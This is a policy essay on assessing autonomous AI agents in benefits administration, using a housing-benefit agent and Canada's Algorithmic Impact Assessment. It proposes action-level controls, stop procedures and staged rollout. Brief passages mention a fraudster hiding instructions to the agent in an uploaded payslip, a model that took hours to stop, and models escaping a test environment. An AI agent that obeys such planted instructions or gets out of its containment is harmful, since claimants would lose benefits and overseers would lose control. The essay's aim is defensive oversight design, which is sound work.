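A benefits office that uses AI to summarise claims can read the summaries before relying on them. If the office also lets the AI send letters, change records and make payments, its actions may affect claimants before any official has checked them. The software is then an AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions with little step-by-step direction.

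A Canadian federal agency that pays housing benefit might use an AI agent to check every year whether 40,000 households still qualify. The agent would read files, write to claimants about missing documents, request records from employers and other agencies, and suspend payments to people who seem to be no longer eligible. Most households would get one polite letter. But if a claimant was in hospital when her letter arrived and didn't reply, the agent could stop her benefit, and her rent would go unpaid.

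### What existing forms assume

Officials designed most assessment forms for software with one stated purpose. A benefits agency can truthfully write that its agent "checks continued eligibility", but a caseworker could then tell the agent, in a single sentence, to find every claimant who has taken in a lodger. Because the agency hasn't bought or launched anything new, this new use wouldn't normally prompt an assessment.

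The forms also tend to cover one type of decision, but the agent makes dozens of choices in each case, such as whom to ask for records, how long to wait for a reply and whether to accept an explanation. The most obvious decision to assess is suspension, which depends on all the others. The Government of Canada's scope guide lists opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so the agency may also have to assess some of the record requests.

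The people an agent will affect are also hard to identify in advance. A file may name a claimant's partner, landlord or lodger, none of whom has applied for anything. An employer who gets a records request learns that an employee claims benefits. Most of the Canadian questions about affected groups concern "clients", so they don't cover these people.

Many safeguards rely on a person approving each result, but agents save money largely because nobody approves each one. Assessors also expect a system to stay much as it was when they examined it, but the supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and some agents choose their own tools. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that an agent might find and choose a service for its task while it runs. Two similar cases could then be processed by different software.

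### How much an agent can do alone

The non-profit METR gives AI models tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

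The 27 hours is how long the work would take a person, and an agent may finish much faster. A caseworker needs far less than 27 hours to review a housing benefit claim, so the job is probably no longer too long for an agent to do in full.

A benefits office can't accept an agent that succeeds only half the time, but METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% success. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

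They are weaker still where the work calls for judgement. In the November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss a deadline is a different task, but it also has no answer key.

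Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose the benefits agent takes 20 steps in each case and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 82% of cases will have none, and some 7,300 of the 40,000 reviews will contain at least one. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, and an agent may catch some itself, but assessors have to find out which ones could lead to someone losing their home.

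### The agent in Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments' published assessments show how many points each answer earned. Three assessments, all completed on version 0.10.0 of the form, show the points for four questions related to autonomy, meaning how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. All four questions remain in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), though the points may have changed since.

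The table compares the benefits agent with an assistant that reads the same files but only advises caseworkers. None of the three departments chose full automation, so its value here is an assumption, set at twice the value of partial automation.

| Question | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the automation partial or full? | 2 | 4 (assumed) |
| Does the system use judgement or discretion? | 4 | 4 |
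| Does it do something no human does at present? | 0 | 2 |
| Does it connect to other IT systems? | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **14** |

Letting the software act adds four points out of a current maximum of 169, or about 2.4%. The agency might also rate the agent's effects on people as more severe, but in these assessments a step from "little to no impact" to "moderate impact" added only one point per question. Unless the assistant's score was already close to the next level, the agent will receive the same impact level. If that is Level II, the agent can suspend payments with no human involved.

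Two Canadian assessments show how little a system's autonomy affects its total score. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives a raw score of 54 to an assistant that helps staff at Canada's procurement department clear old pay cases "without ever taking action itself". The immigration department has tools that approve the eligibility of routine work-permit applicants and record the approval automatically, before an officer makes the final decision. Their raw score, in the assessment published by the Government of Canada, is 52. The assistant scored higher partly because its clients are vulnerable, which added three points, and because the project needed new policy authority, which added two. Both are good reasons to be careful, but together they add more to the score than the power to approve applicants' eligibility does.

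The form also counts "intermediate decisions" as partial automation. The agency could describe a suspension as intermediate if an officer later decides whether to end the benefit for good. This would keep the answer at two points. It might even satisfy the Level III rule that a human must make the final decision, although the claimant could have spent two months without rent money by then.

The assessment records only one answer, or none, about much of what matters in an agent. The department rates the reversibility of "the decision" once, although a letter and a suspension differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed. Connections to other systems get a yes-or-no answer, so a tool that can only look up an address gets the same four points as one that can stop a payment. Even that answer can be unreliable. In its assessment of the employment insurance model that sorts recalculations,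 the Government of Canada records that the model connects to other IT systems, but also gives it a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no connections to any other.

The 2025 text has a question about who is allowed to use the system, but none about what the system is allowed to do. Version 0.10.0 gave two points if staff could override the system's decisions and one if the department logged each override. The 2025 text keeps the question about logging but drops the one about whether staff can override decisions. No question covers who can switch the system off, or how quickly.

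A conscientious department could put most of this in the text boxes. The 2025 version also has useful questions about whether the system keeps learning and whether fraudsters might exploit it. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Treasury Board decides a question's points by its significance relative to the others. The Board could therefore give autonomy more weight. This would move more agents up a level, but an official still couldn't tell from the total which of the agent's actions is the dangerous one.

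### An extended assessment

A form for agents could keep the existing questions and add eight fields:

1. the degree of autonomy for each action
2. the tools and actions the agent may use
3. how far the agency can reverse each action
4. the effects passed on to other systems
5. interaction with other agents
6. who can stop the agent, and how fast
7. who answers for mistakes among developer, deployer and user
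8. the changes that trigger a reassessment

This is a proposed form, not an official one. Several of its fields adapt published ideas, credited below, but the combination is new. The limits and figures for the benefits agent are illustrative.

The agency's assessment differs from Canada's form mainly in treating each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between predicting, recommending, deciding and carrying out the decision. An agent may be allowed to do one of these but not the next. For example, it could predict that a claimant has moved and recommend a suspension, while an officer makes the decision and a payment clerk carries it out.

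Darapaneni and colleagues also propose "action control". Ordinary access control determines which data a program can open. Action control also limits what the program may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. The benefits agent could be allowed to infer from payslips that someone's income has risen, but not from bank records that she has a new partner. The payment system should enforce these limits itself, because an agent can misread or ignore a written instruction.

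| Action | What the agent may do alone | What the agency can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Open the files on its case list | It can close access, but can't recover leaked information |
| Write to claimants | Send any of 12 approved letters | It can send a correction, though the claimant may already have acted on the mistake |
| Request records | Ask three named public agencies for listed documents | It can delete the records, but the recipient still knows about the claim |
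| Suspend payments | Nothing; it may only propose a suspension | It can repay the money, but can't reverse an eviction |

The last column matters most in deciding where to require approval. A suspension is reversible for the claimant in hospital only if the payments resume before the landlord acts, so the agency should also record that time limit. If local landlords usually start proceedings after 30 days of arrears and an appeal takes 45 days, the suspension is not reversible in practice, even though officials can restore the payments later.

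### Effects beyond the agency

A correct action can still cause harm once other systems respond to it. Neumann and Singh call this a cascade and give the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee tells the chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the case as a crisis. The passing remark ends up in a formal report at work. Testing each component separately could miss the problem, as with the streaming company's linked programs.

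Suppose the benefits agency shares the status of people's payments with a city housing office. The AI agent suspends a tenant's payments, the housing office receives the update overnight, and its software marks the tenant as likely to fall behind on rent. A week later, an officer at the benefits agency reverses the suspension, but the housing office's software has no way to register that the suspension was a mistake, so the tenant remains marked.

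The agency should list each system that receives the agent's output, what that system does with it and how a correction reaches it. It could test this before launch by sending an invented suspension and its reversal through the whole chain. Neumann and Singh doubt that any one organisation can normally see all the components, since each tends to see only the ones it manages. They are even harder to track when an agent picks services as it works. The simplest remedy is to limit the agent to connections the agency has listed, though this gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

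The assessment form needs a separate field for other people's agents. Some claimants will use an AI assistant to answer the agency's letters, and large employers may have agents that reply to requests for records. An employer's agent might fail to find a misspelled name and reply that no such person works there. If the benefits agent treats that reply as evidence of a lost job, the two agents will have created a suspicion that no human has reviewed.

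The agency could require the agent to confirm such an answer with a person before proposing a suspension, and cap the number of messages it exchanges with another agent. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend keeping a record that links the source data to each decision, action and effect, and notes whenever one agent passes work to another. An officer could use this record to find the misspelling. It would also help when a "poisoned document" leads to an action, a danger they describe. For example, a fraudster could hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded payslip.

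### Stopping the agent and answering for it

OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its research model in September 2026, even with staff at hand. A benefits agency may have nobody on duty. Suppose the agency lets its agent suspend payments without approval, and an update at 6 p.m. on Friday makes the agent misread dates. If it suspends payments to 30 households an hour until staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday, it will have stopped 1,860 payments.

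The assessment should name the people who can stop the agent, state when they are available and give the longest acceptable delay in stopping it. A cap on the agent's actions is just as important. If the payment system accepts no more than 50 automated suspensions a day, the same fault can affect at most 200 households between Friday and Monday. The agency should also rehearse stopping the agent, because it will leave work half done. Somebody has to cancel the queued letters and extend the deadlines of claimants who have already received one.

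Responsibility can be harder to assign. The developer trained the model, the agency deployed it, and a caseworker may have told it to clear the backlog by Friday. Neumann and Singh argue that when several organisations control different components, it is hard to tell who caused a problem and who should fix it. The agency can settle part of this beforehand by requiring the developer, in its contract, to give notice of model changes and help investigate errors, and by setting rules on which instructions caseworkers may give.

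Claimants shouldn't have to understand any of this. The agency took away their money, so the agency should restore it and then argue with its supplier. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, made a similar point at a conference in October 2026, saying that if you give a gun to a child, "you are still responsible for the consequences" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, FedScoop).

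### When to assess again

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews if a system's environment changes rapidly. A supplier's new model could lead the agent to write different letters and accept different excuses. But it might not clearly count as a change that requires an updated assessment, because the agent would have the same job and tools.

Fixed schedules can't keep up with this. If time horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two, AI Now's suggested renewal period. The agency therefore needs reassessment triggers tied to events:

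- a new model, or a new version of the old one
- a new tool, action or source of data
- a new type of benefit or group of claimants
- a connection to another organisation's agent
- a rise in successful appeals above a set rate

A full reassessment for every model update would be excessive. The agency could keep 500 past cases with known answers, including some with hidden traps, and run each new version on them. If the results stay within agreed limits, an official would sign a short note. Any new power, such as permission to recover overpayments from a bank account, should get its own full assessment, however well the agent has performed at other tasks.

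### Widening the limits in stages

Amsterdam's welfare model did worse with real applicants than in its tests, so the agency shouldn't give its agent full powers based on an assessment form alone. It can limit the agent's powers at first and expand them only when recorded results justify it.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Works on copies of old files and contacts nobody | Specialists agree with its proposals, and it stays within its permissions |
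| Full approval | Works on live cases; officers approve every letter, request and suspension | Few corrections, with no group of claimants much worse off |
| Partial approval | Sends approved letters and requests alone; officers decide on suspensions | No wrongful suspension among a set number of proposals |
| Limited power | Suspends payments alone in one simple type of case, under a daily cap | None; the agency checks a random sample indefinitely |

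Approvals are good evidence about an agent only if officers read what they approve. If they accept 99% of the agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent or the officers may have stopped paying attention. The agency can find out by planting 40 bad proposals among the real ones. If officers catch 38, their approvals have some value as evidence, but if they catch only 24, the agency should improve the review before it relaxes any controls on the agent.

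The last step requires a surprisingly large number of cases. If officers find no wrongful suspensions among 300 proposals, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But with 2,000 suspensions a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 20 households a year wrongly losing their rent money. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 proposals without a mistake, which would take a year and a half to collect.

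A new model would make much of that evidence out of date, so an agency whose supplier releases one every few months may never gather enough to let the agent suspend payments alone. The agency can still use the better model straight away for everything else, and requiring an officer to sign 2,000 suspensions a year is a fairly small burden, though some officials will find the requirement absurd if the newest model is also the best.

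### Can anyone list what an agent will do?

Nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended agent might write or plan, but assessors can examine the short list of permissions that limit what it can change. If the payment system accepts only proposals, the agent can't suspend a benefit through that system, whatever it plans.

This approach depends on the barriers holding, and OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026. Letters are also harder to limit than payments. An agent that writes its own could threaten someone, promise money the agency doesn't owe or reveal a partner's income, all through a tool it has permission to use. Restricting the agent to the 12 approved letters prevents most of this, but claimants with unusual questions will have to wait for a person.

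Some effects will still be missing from the list. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the government's digital policy, tells agencies to consider whether a complex or novel use of AI has impacts that its assessment tool doesn't cover. Agencies must assess those impacts too, and the DTA wants them to report gaps to help it improve the tool. Canada could adopt the same rule without waiting for the next revision of its form.

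A more practical complaint is that forms will get longer. Canada's is already long, and eight fields for each of four actions would add 32 answers. Agencies will also have many agents, some of which staff may set up in an afternoon. Agents that only read public documents and draft notes for their users don't need the extra fields, so one question about whether an agent can contact anyone or change any record could exempt most of them. An agency could also assess a shared tool, such as the letter system, once and refer to that assessment each time. It would still have more paperwork for agents that can stop somebody's income, but that extra work is justified.

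### Who has time to check?

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department, told the same October conference that keeping a human in the loop is "untenable" because government no longer has the resources. He wants agents to do the work and report back. He would give them "minimal privileges" and let them run without a person only if the agency had a strong risk management framework, had analysed its networks and isolated part of them. He also called for national rules on AI, citing railways and nuclear energy as examples of good regulation.

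Rojas is right that people can't approve everything. If the benefits agent takes 20 actions in each of 40,000 cases a year and an officer spends a minute checking each action, the checks will take about 13,300 hours, or eight full-time jobs. But his precautions mostly protect the agency's networks. Software that monitors for intruders won't flag a secure message from an authorised agent that stops the wrong person's rent payments.

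Reviewing only the actions that are hard to undo takes much less staff time. If the agent proposes suspending 5% of the households, or 2,000, and an officer spends 15 minutes on each proposal, the agency needs 500 hours a year, about a third of one job. There is some evidence that staff can keep making the decisions and still save time. PSPC reports that its pay assistant has cut handling time by an average of 22% for one type of old case, with staff making every decision. That is the department's own figure for a prototype, and an agent working alone would presumably save more. But if a government can't spare the staff time to check 2,000 suspensions, it should probably suspend fewer people.

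### Liability and licences

Some people would prefer to replace impact assessments with liability, making agencies or developers pay for the harm their agents do. Liability has the advantage of depending on what happened rather than on what an official predicted, and it would also give agencies a reason to keep good records. But a household that loses $600 for a month is unlikely to sue, and if it loses its apartment as a result, a court can't give the apartment back.

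Automatic compensation would avoid the lawsuits, but if the amount were too low, an agency that looked only at its budget would drop the review. If the agency owed $500, on top of the missing benefit, for each of 20 wrongful suspensions a year, it would pay $10,000. Having officers who cost $50 an hour review all 2,000 proposals would cost $25,000. Even if the review prevented every mistake, it would save money only if compensation exceeded $1,250 per household.

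Licensing would at least let a regulator act before any harm occurred, by refusing to approve an agent for public benefits work unless it kept a complete log, stayed within limits set by other systems and stopped on command. Small agencies would gain most, since they can't test a supplier's promises themselves. But the regulator wouldn't know that the housing office in one city never removes a mark from a tenant's file, or that appeals there take 45 days. The agency can find out both, and should have to do so before its agent proposes the first suspension.
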